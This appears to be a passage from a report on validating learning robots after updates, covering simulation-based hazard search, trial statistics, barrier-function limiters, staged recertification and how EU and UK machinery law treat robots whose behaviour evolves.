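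People's ability to intervene is the only one of the five layers that still applies once the update is in use. They can pause further learning, restore an earlier version, or lock a component such as a tested walking controller. Pausing and restoring are familiar from other software, but automatic enforcement of safety standards on robots is still only an idea. Nguyen and colleagues suggest translating the standards into rules that a computer can check against each proposed update. Their proposal is modeled on ShieldAgent, which checks the actions of software agents and has a recall of 90.1%, meaning it misses about one violation in ten.

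If all these checks fail, SafeFall provides a last physical defence. It predicts when a humanoid is about to fall and moves it into a protective posture. Researchers tested it by pulling a full-sized robot over with ropes. SafeFall protects the robot's vulnerable parts, but someone standing underneath would need a different safeguard.

### Searching the sorting cell for violations

Someone still has to choose what a simulation test will simulate. Adigun and colleagues begin with a risk assessment of the sorting cell. They list features of the surroundings that could affect the learned components, such as light level, belt speed, camera position and the contrast between the operator and the background. They give each feature a range, which for light might be 100 to 10,000 lux. Camilli and colleagues also vary the person's speed from 0 to 2 metres per second and the robot's from 0.5 to 2.

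Next, they define the event that the test should look for. "Insufficient distance" occurs when the gap between the person and the arm falls below the current safety zone. The simulator measures this gap throughout each run.

Trying every combination would take too long. Five features with ten values each give 100,000 combinations, which would take about 35 days to simulate at 30 seconds each. Adigun and colleagues instead use a search that learns from each run. If the person and the arm came closer together at a higher belt speed, the search tries similar settings, which may bring them closer still.

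In one simulated case, the search changed the belt speed from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second. The objects and the arm moved faster, and the required safety zone expanded. The arm was no longer synchronised with the objects, and the last one fell off the end of the belt. Meanwhile, the operator's left hand was very close to the arm but partly hidden from the camera. Testing the classifier on stored images would not have revealed this hazard, because it arose from the combination of speed, timing and camera position.

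Once the search has produced many safe and unsafe runs, software summarises them as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. In the published example, light below 100 lux almost always led to a violation. An engineer can install a lamp and forbid operation below that level. In brighter light, violations occurred only with particular combinations of other features, which the engineer can recreate as extra training data.

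A new policy can also make unchanged safety equipment inadequate. *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (2020) describes a cell with a light curtain, a set of beams that stops the robot when a person crosses them. The researchers changed the robot's position and path so that its elbow stuck out into a maintenance bay. The curtain still worked, but it was too close to the robot to stop it in time. The hazard appears only if the worker enters at the wrong moment, so the search varied the worker's behaviour, combining eight short actions into each 1.6-second episode.

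After each update, the engineer should rerun every case that has produced a violation so far and then search again, since the new policy may fail in different places. The search can find only hazards that the simulator represents. If the simulated operator never leans across the belt to catch a falling object, a clean result is no evidence that the robot handles that movement safely. The engineer also can't use the search to estimate how often violations will happen at work, because it is designed to concentrate on dangerous conditions.

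### What 300 clean trials show

Estimating a rate requires trials that resemble normal use. Let p be the chance of a safety violation in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% for n = 300 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If 300 trials produce no violations, the engineer can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 1%. For a larger number of trials, n, with no violations, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. If one violation occurs, the engineer needs about 473 trials in total to support the same 1% claim.

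A 1% limit on the violation rate is a weak guarantee for a machine that repeats its task all day. If the sorting cell handles an object every ten seconds, it could average one violation every 17 minutes. The engineer would need about 300,000 trials without a violation, or 35 days of continuous operation, to lower the limit to one in 100,000. The 20 successful beam crossings are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%.

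The trials must also be independent. Ten objects sorted in the same minute, under the same light and by the same operator, may all succeed for the same reason. If 300 trials fall into 30 groups, and the trials in each group always succeed or fail together, they provide only 30 independent results, and the limit rises from 1% to about 9.5%. An engineer gets more information from spreading the trials across operators, times of day and batches of objects.

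The sorting cell's classifier keeps learning, so 300 trials could also be spread over dozens of slightly different policies. The engineer could freeze the classifier between tested releases. The classifier could instead keep learning within fixed limits, provided the tests cover the most dangerous behaviour those limits permit.

### When old trials still count

Repeating 300,000 trials after every small update would make updates impractical. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) criticises the usual practice of either keeping all the old evidence or discarding it. The paper concerns self-driving cars that have driven safely in one area and then move to a related one. It gives the earlier experience less weight and combines it with new experience using conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only prior beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation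 assumes the worst case consistent with them.

The method can also apply when a new system replaces an old one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes earlier research on cases where evidence suggests that the new system is "no worse" than the old one.

A simplified calculation shows how much testing this can save. Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before any new trials, that the updated cell has a violation rate of at most 0.1%. After n clean trials, the lowest justified confidence that the rate is no more than 1% is

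θ(0.999)ⁿ / (θ(0.999)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(0.99)ⁿ)

To reach 95%, the cell needs 83 new trials if θ is 90%, 173 if it is 80%, and 326 if it is 50%. The last figure exceeds 300 because the calculation assumes that any rate above 1% is only just above 1%, and therefore hard to detect.

The conclusion then depends on how the assessor justifies θ. If an update only lowers the arm's top speed, most earlier results probably still apply, though the engineer should check that the slower arm keeps in step with the belt. If the update replaces the vision network that detects the operator, years of operation without failures under the old network provide little evidence about what the new one will miss. Changes in the person matter too. If the woman at home could push the spoon away during earlier trials but no longer can, those trials don't show that the same movement is safe for her now.

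### Safety limits outside the learned policy

The testing burden falls if a separate limiter can block dangerous movements whatever the policy does. A mechanical stop or a cap on force does this simply. A control barrier function is a more flexible limiter, which slows the arm as it approaches a boundary. Let d be the distance between arm and person, and d_min the smallest acceptable distance. The spare distance is h = d − d_min, and the limiter requires

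dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α sets how quickly the arm may use up the spare distance. With d_min = 0.3 metres and α = 1 per second, the gap may shrink by up to 1 metre per second when the person is 1.3 metres away, but by only 0.2 when the person is half a metre away. At 0.3 metres it may not shrink at all. If the policy requests a faster approach, the limiter substitutes the closest command that obeys the rule.

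Nguyen and colleagues describe versions that predict where a person's hand will go and widen the margin when the prediction is uncertain. One way is to subtract twice the standard deviation of the prediction error from h. If poor light raises that standard deviation from 5 to 15 centimetres, the extra margin grows from 10 to 30 centimetres. With the person half a metre away, the arm could approach slowly in good light but would have to back away in poor light. A fixed margin large enough for the worst light would keep the arm needlessly far away in good light.

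The guarantee depends on accurate information. If the camera misses the person, d is wrong, and if a heavier gripper slows the arm's braking, the arm may not be able to carry out the limiter's command. An overconfident prediction makes the margin too small. Even without these errors, the person's own movement can break the rule. If someone walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second from 1.3 metres away, the arm has to retreat at 0.6 metres per second to comply, which is impossible if there is a wall behind it.

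Rules can also conflict, for example when a humanoid reaches into a cabinet and every movement brings some part of it too close to a surface. One method relaxes the limits as little as possible, which keeps the robot from freezing but no longer guarantees that it stays within every limit. A distance rule also doesn't stop a feeding robot from serving soup that is too hot. Because that robot has to come close to a person's face, it needs limits on force and speed instead of distance.

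Some designs, such as the stair-climbing humanoid's, build the barrier into training instead of using a separate limiter. This can make movement smoother because the policy learns to stay within the limits, but retraining could then weaken the protection. Updates could also weaken a limiter that learns its own boundary during use, so they need as much checking as updates to the policy.

Engineers can also use a fixed limiter, if the robot has one, to detect problems. If the limiter corrected 2 in every 1,000 commands before an update and corrects 40 in every 1,000 afterwards, the new policy is producing many more commands that need correction. That increase justifies an investigation even if nobody has been hurt.

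### Returning to service in stages

Another survey, *Physical AI* (2026), recommends starting high-risk tests in simulation, with real hardware connected to a simulated environment, or in a restricted workspace before widening the robot's operation. Developers should check whether the robot performs new tasks better, keeps its old abilities and recovers from failures more reliably, and how much human effort the change took. The results should hold across independent tasks, different batches of objects and sustained operation.

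In the sorting cell, the new classifier could first run on live images while the old one still controls the arm. If the two disagree on 40 of 2,000 objects, an engineer can inspect only those 40, though this won't reveal mistakes that both make. This comparison puts nobody at risk, but it can't show how operators will react to the arm's new movements, so low-speed trials are still necessary. The new version could control the arm during these trials, with soft objects and a supervisor present, before moving to normal speed and other operators.

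Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, set out a similar route for robots whose permissions have been reduced or suspended. At first, a person confirms every consequential action before the robot carries it out. The robot then works under full supervision for a set period and range of tasks. Before it regains its permissions, an audit must establish what went wrong and confirm the repair. A robot that had lost its authorisation completely must also go through full certification again. Eide and Holt argue that without a clear way back, operators would have a reason to hide problems.

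Each stage needs a condition for rollback, and the developers need a complete earlier version to return to. Restoring the policy file alone may not be enough. The system in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* keeps written advice about when to use its learned policy. If a new policy performs badly, the system may store advice to avoid it. After a rollback, the planner would wrongly apply that advice to the old policy, so the software rewrites the advice to name the right version and marks it as unverified. A home robot would similarly have to restore the alarm limits that match its old policy, but it should keep what the woman has told it since the update.

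An older version of the system may not suit current conditions. For example, a feeding robot's policy from two years ago might assume that its user can hold a cup when she no longer can. A better fallback for her would be a restricted mode, such as one in which the robot moves slowly and asks before each mouthful. Developers would retest this mode as her condition changes.

### Narrowing permissions or certifying again

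Eide and Holt's paper, a November 2026 draft from the company Wybe Labs, extends this approach to the whole working life of a robot. They call it delta management. Certification defines a region B of acceptable states, and monitoring estimates how far the present state S(t) lies outside it:

Δ(t) = inf ‖S(t) − b‖, taken over all b in B

This is the distance to the nearest acceptable state. If the certificate covers belt speeds from 0.1 to 0.3 metres per second and the belt runs at 0.5, the distance for that feature is 0.2 metres per second. A real robot has many such features, and Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody can yet combine their distances into one reliable number. They propose monitoring indirect measures instead.

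The response depends on what has changed. If the robot's own behaviour has drifted from what the assessors certified, its permissions narrow automatically, perhaps to fewer tasks or a smaller area. If the surroundings have gradually changed, the certificate no longer describes the place where the robot works, so the operator must have the robot recertified or revise the conditions in which it may operate. A sudden move into an unauthorised area requires an immediate safety response.

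The distinction helps identify the right repair, but a robot can remain unsafe until that repair is finished. In the dimly lit cell from the earlier calculation, the robot needed 1.61 metres to stop safely and was still using 1.09. A new certification might take weeks, so the operator should slow the arm or enlarge its safety zone at once, even though the original fault lies in the lighting. That would fit another of the proposal's principles, which makes permissions easy to narrow but requires human review to widen them. Eide and Holt apply this review even to a robot that performs better than its certificate specifies, because it may be getting easier tasks.

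Stopping a robot immediately when its permission is withdrawn can be unsafe. If a care robot is lifting someone from a bed into a wheelchair, an abrupt stop could leave the person suspended. Under the proposal, the robot would slow down, bring the person to a supported position and call for a qualified person. If nobody came in time, it would make a controlled stop. Collisions and breaches of the force limit could still trigger an emergency stop.

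The proposal bases permissions on the worst confirmed behaviour rather than the average, which would make it harder to overlook a skill lost in an update. It acts on a bad reading only after a second reading or an investigation confirms it. This precaution is necessary because a faulty sensor with a 1% chance each day of producing a very low score would have about a 97% chance of producing at least one in a year. Confirmed failures become compulsory tests at the next certification.

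Eide and Holt have not tested any of this on a robot or in simulation. They offer no values for the thresholds and ask others to contribute data. They also declare a commercial interest, since Wybe Labs develops tools for governing autonomous systems.

The proposal is unclear about how to treat a change in the user. It separates the robot from its surroundings, so the woman's illness would presumably count as a change in the surroundings and require repeated certification. If each certification took 300 mouthfuls, at 30 per meal, she would have to eat ten meals under test conditions every time. The trials also would not be independent, since they would all come from one person over a few days.

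## What standards and law require when a robot changes

Machine safety has traditionally relied on a single assessment. The manufacturer finalizes the design, identifies hazards, adds protection and declares that the finished machine meets the rules, expecting that it will then stay the same. This approach doesn't suit a sorting cell whose classifier changes after every object, or a home robot that stays the same while its user's illness progresses. Standards and laws have begun to cover machines that learn, but most of the duties they impose still start when somebody alters a machine, so gradual changes in people or surroundings often trigger no duty.

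### Standards for factories, homes and humanoids

ISO 10218 covers the industrial robot in one part and the complete application in another. Its 2025 edition replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application" because whether an arm is safe to work beside depends on where it moves and what it holds, such as a foam block or a knife.

The risk assessment therefore covers the application, and whoever changes the application has to revisit it. Usually that is the integrator, the company that turns a robot into a working cell. But a factory can be its own integrator, so if its engineers fit a new gripper or give the arm another task, they have to reassess the risks. The US edition, R15.06-2025, adopts both ISO parts. A3, the trade association responsible for it, planned a third part on the duties of companies that use robot cells.

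This works for deliberate changes, but not for gradual deterioration such as a fading lamp. In the EU, an older law on work equipment, Directive 2009/104/EC, partly covers such deterioration. Employers must maintain their equipment, have it inspected regularly if deterioration could make it dangerous, and have it inspected again after events such as modifications or accidents. This helps in the sorting cell only if someone realises that the lamp belongs on the inspection list.

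ISO 10218 excludes consumer products and healthcare robots, so it doesn't cover the robot in the home of the woman with the muscle disease. ISO 13482 (2014) sets safety requirements for personal care robots, including mobile servants and robots that physically assist people, and counts wrong autonomous decisions among the hazards. It excludes medical devices, which have their own rules. A robot arm sold to treat patients can therefore fall under different rules from a similar arm sold to fetch drinks.

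Standards for humanoids are at an earlier stage. ISO has been drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Cutting the power makes most industrial robots safe, but it can make a humanoid fall on someone.

### EU rules on behaviour that evolves

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers of machines with "self-evolving behaviour" to include in their risk assessments the hazards they can foresee from the machine's intended evolution.

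Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space and remain correctable at all times. Its control system must also prevent the machine or an operator from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A commercial version of the sorting cell could therefore learn a new shade of red from its operator, but not a shorter safety distance.

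The Machinery Regulation also requires the machine to keep data on its safety software's decisions for one year and a log of safety software versions for five. These periods suit sudden failures better than slow drift. If a person detector deteriorated over three years before an accident, investigators could find out which versions had run, but decision data from the first two years might be gone. Keeping decision data longer would help them, though it could also mean storing more information about how operators move.

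If a safety function, such as stopping when a person comes close, relies on machine learning with self-evolving behaviour, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it. When the system is built into a larger machine, this requirement applies only to the learned safety system.

It is unclear how many systems this covers. Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the law gives no explicit technical definition of self-evolving behaviour, and that most deployed models no longer learn. On a narrow reading, a person detector that developers train and then freeze would not qualify. Intertek favours a reading based on what a system can do, not just on when it learns. The law firm Gowling WLG assumes in its summary, *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), that any use of machine learning for safety functions will require a notified body.

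Under the narrow reading, a manufacturer could freeze a detector to avoid this requirement, then retrain it offline every month. However, devices that detect people are on a second list in the Machinery Regulation, and manufacturers may assess products on that list themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that create a legal presumption of compliance.

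Neither the standards nor the official guidance was ready in spring 2026. According to draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), reviewers were checking about 670 existing standards against the new law and would add restrictions where the standards did not cover requirements such as AI safety. The guide to the law, still in preparation, will not be binding. France also argued at the meeting that a draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard on machinery risks, conflicts with the law because it would allow alternatives where physical guards are impractical. The outcome could affect robots that work without a fence.

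Industry associations had cited this sort of uncertainty when they asked for more time. According to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which objected, they wanted to postpone outside assessment of learned safety functions until at least 24 months after the guide covered the topic. IBF Solutions, which follows machinery law, reports that the industry's updated paper dropped the request without giving a reason.

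### When a change makes someone the manufacturer

After a machine has gone on sale or into use, the most important legal category is substantial modification. Under the Machinery Regulation, a physical or digital change counts only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
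- It makes further protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require a change to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

A company that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the affected machinery. It must assess the machine and declare, on its sole responsibility, that the machine complies. People who modify their own machines for private use are exempt. The woman at home would not become her robot's manufacturer by fitting a longer spoon holder, but a care company that did the same to its robots might.

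The third condition makes the category narrow. The dimly lit cell described earlier was dangerous but would fall outside it, because nobody had modified the cell and a new lamp or distance setting would have fixed the problem. The manufacturer might still be at fault for not planning for a lamp failure, because protective measures have to address risks over the machine's foreseeable lifetime.

The woman's illness does not modify her robot either. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to allow for differences in operators' strength and stamina when they design a machine, but it doesn't require anyone to repeat the assessment because she has become weaker. The regulation may not apply to her robot at all, since it excludes household appliances covered by EU rules on electrical or radio equipment. It is debatable whether an arm that fetches cups and feeds people is a household appliance.

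### The dispute over the 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI, including data quality, human oversight and monitoring after sale. Machinery safety components based on machine learning were going to fall under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, took machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Until suitable machinery standards exist, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act.

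The argument for the change is that two overlapping laws could require a manufacturer to document and assess the same detector twice. The 2026 amendment also requires protection consistent with the AI Act, so it is meant to simplify the procedure without lowering safety.

ETUC disputes this in an article for Social Europe, arguing that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. The amendment's preamble supports this point, since it describes how companies can fold AI risks into their existing risk and quality management. ETUC also fears that the Commission will transfer only a weakened version of the safeguards. It argues that standards can't make up for that because they can only explain how to meet legal requirements, not create them.

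Its complaint about a two-year limbo is weaker, because the 2026 amendment also postponed the high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products, from August 2027 to August 2028. If the Commission meets its deadline, the high-risk rules will apply to machinery no later than to those products. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation's rules on self-evolving behaviour will apply from January 2027, although they don't cover matters such as data governance or bias.

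The concern about completeness is better founded. The 2026 amendment lists the parts of the AI Act that the delegated acts must reflect, but not Article 26, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to monitor it, and employers to inform workers before using it at work. The delegated acts will amend an annex about how manufacturers design and build machines, so the annex is unlikely to include duties on employers. Unless another law imposes these duties, an operator beside a sorting cell could have less right to be told about a learned safety system than workers have with other high-risk AI.

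The unions also worry that a narrower definition of "safety component" might exclude AI that brakes a forklift when it detects a person, an example from the Social Europe article. The adopted wording should cover such a system, because its purpose is to prevent injury and its failure would endanger people. But the amendment's preamble excludes systems intended solely for user assistance or convenience, so a manufacturer could try to avoid the rules by selling the system as driver assistance.

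Machinery's move does not affect the AI Act's separate rules on managing workers. If an employer used the sorting cell's fatigue estimates to decide who keeps a job, that use would probably still be high-risk, and the relevant duties would apply from 2 December 2027.

### The UK follows most of the EU's approach

Great Britain plans to stay close to the EU rules. In its *Government response to the call for evidence on machinery safety legislation* (February 2026), the UK government said it would continue to accept machinery with the EU's CE marking and would introduce similar measures of its own. Of 48 respondents, 45 supported continued recognition and 43 supported a similar approach. Those who opposed either idea outright wanted stricter standards. Respondents had mixed views on compulsory outside assessment, and some warned about cost and a shortage of assessors.

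Without new legislation, Great Britain would not accept machines that meet the new EU requirements from 20 January 2027. According to IPAF's *UK Moves to Support Transition to New EU Machinery Regulation*, the government laid draft legislation before Parliament on 1 June. Gowling WLG expects Great Britain to follow the EU on outside assessment of learned safety functions too, but the February response contains no commitment to this.

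Northern Ireland applies the EU regulation under its post-Brexit arrangements. The UK government expects the 2026 amendment to have little immediate effect there, because few machinery products are likely to meet the high-risk threshold. In the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Follow Up Response from DSC Meeting* (2026), one member asked which products and companies this assessment covered.

### Changes agreed in advance

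Providers can avoid a full assessment after every update by having planned changes assessed together with the original system. Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. But if the system continues to learn, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the documentation for the first assessment.

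This rule no longer applies directly to machinery, and the delegated acts don't have to reflect Article 43. They must reflect the AI Act's documentation requirements, which cover planned changes. A robot manufacturer might therefore have to describe its planned changes without any explicit assurance that following the plan avoids a new assessment. The words "foreseen or planned" in the Machinery Regulation may give similar protection, but they don't specify how detailed the plan must be or who must approve it.

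The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more developed procedure called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the intended modifications, sets out how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission for each one. In its guidance, the FDA also asks whether changes will happen automatically and whether they will be the same on every device, which matters for robots that adapt to individuals.

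For example, a plan for a hand-therapy robot could let the forgetting factor, which controls how fast the robot withdraws help, vary between 0.5 and 0.8 for each patient. The robot would return to its previous setting if the patient's own effort fell. The plan would not cover using the same robot to train walking.

A plan for the sorting cell could let the classifier learn up to ten colours but prohibit changes to the arm's speed, paths or safety distance. Each night the cell could test itself on stored images and undo the day's learning if accuracy on any colour was more than three percentage points below that of the version originally assessed. A home robot is harder to plan for because the manufacturer could specify how the spoon slows down as the woman's grip weakens, but can't list everything she may want from the robot in three years.

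### Does planned drift count as foreseen?

The Machinery Regulation doesn't specify whether a robot's gradual changes count as foreseen if they stay within limits set by the manufacturer, and no court can settle this before the regulation applies.

There are good reasons to think it does count. The law requires manufacturers to assess a machine's intended evolution. That assessment would be of little use if every learned change required a new one. A cell that learns from an object every ten seconds would then need constant reassessment and could never be put into service.

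However, a manufacturer can foresee that a classifier will change without foreseeing how. A statement in the manual that only says "the system improves with use" would cover almost any result. Small permitted losses can also add up over many updates, and the law doesn't explicitly require anyone to compare the latest version with the one originally assessed.

It is also unclear who would be responsible if the drift did amount to a substantial modification. The obligations fall on the person or company that carries out the modification. An operator who puts red objects in the red box alters the classifier with each placement, but is hardly redesigning the cell. The factory that turned learning on and the manufacturer that built the learning system are more plausible candidates.

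Dangerous drift would be unlawful even under a generous answer. The control system should block any planned change that could create a hazard, and a manufacturer that learns it failed to do so must correct, withdraw or recall the machine. The dispute is mainly about who must reassess the robot, and when, if nothing has obviously gone wrong.

### Three changes to the sorting cell

The laboratory's own cell may be exempt, because the Machinery Regulation excludes machinery specially designed for research and temporary laboratory use. Suppose instead a factory buys a commercial version in 2027. It has a learned person detector, and its instructions allow belt speeds up to 0.3 metres per second.

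First, the factory adds yellow objects and a fourth box. The classifier performs no safety function, so no notified body is needed. Under ISO 10218, the factory should check the new objects and the position of the box. If the manufacturer provided for extra colours and the arm stays within its defined space, the change is not a substantial modification. The manufacturer's plan should allow for the arm acting on weaker evidence, because by Rimawi's formula the minimum confidence threshold falls from about 0.38 with three classes to 0.30 with four.

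The answer could change if the yellow objects were knives, which would create a new hazard. The factory might then have to install a light curtain and connect it to the safety controller. If it did, and the manufacturer had not planned for sharp objects, the factory would have made a substantial modification and taken on the manufacturer's obligations.

Next, somebody retrains the person detector to recognise workers in new grey overalls. This change needs testing most, because the detector may now miss people it used to detect. If a notified body has examined the type, a manufacturer making this change must report any modification that may affect compliance and obtain additional approval.

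If the factory retrains the detector without the manufacturer's involvement, it is unclear whether the change counts as a substantial modification. The change is unplanned and may increase the risk, but it qualifies only if it also makes further protection necessary. Adding a laser scanner to make up for a worse detector could meet that condition, but restoring the old version would not. Read literally, the definition can exclude a harmful update to the software that protects the operator. The factory would still have to inspect the cell as an employer and, if it follows ISO 10218, reassess it under that standard. The manufacturer might also have to explain why the control system allowed the retraining.

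Finally, the factory raises the belt speed to 0.5 metres per second. No learning is involved, but the arm and the operator came too close together at this speed in simulations by Adigun and colleagues. The new speed is outside the instructions, so the factory should reassess the risk before running the belt that fast. The change is probably substantial if it requires a new scanner connected to the safety controller, but probably not if a slower arm or a larger zone in the existing settings is enough. If the manufacturer had approved 0.5 metres per second from the start, the faster belt would be a planned change and would not trigger a new assessment, even if the lamp had faded and the gripper had worn since that approval.
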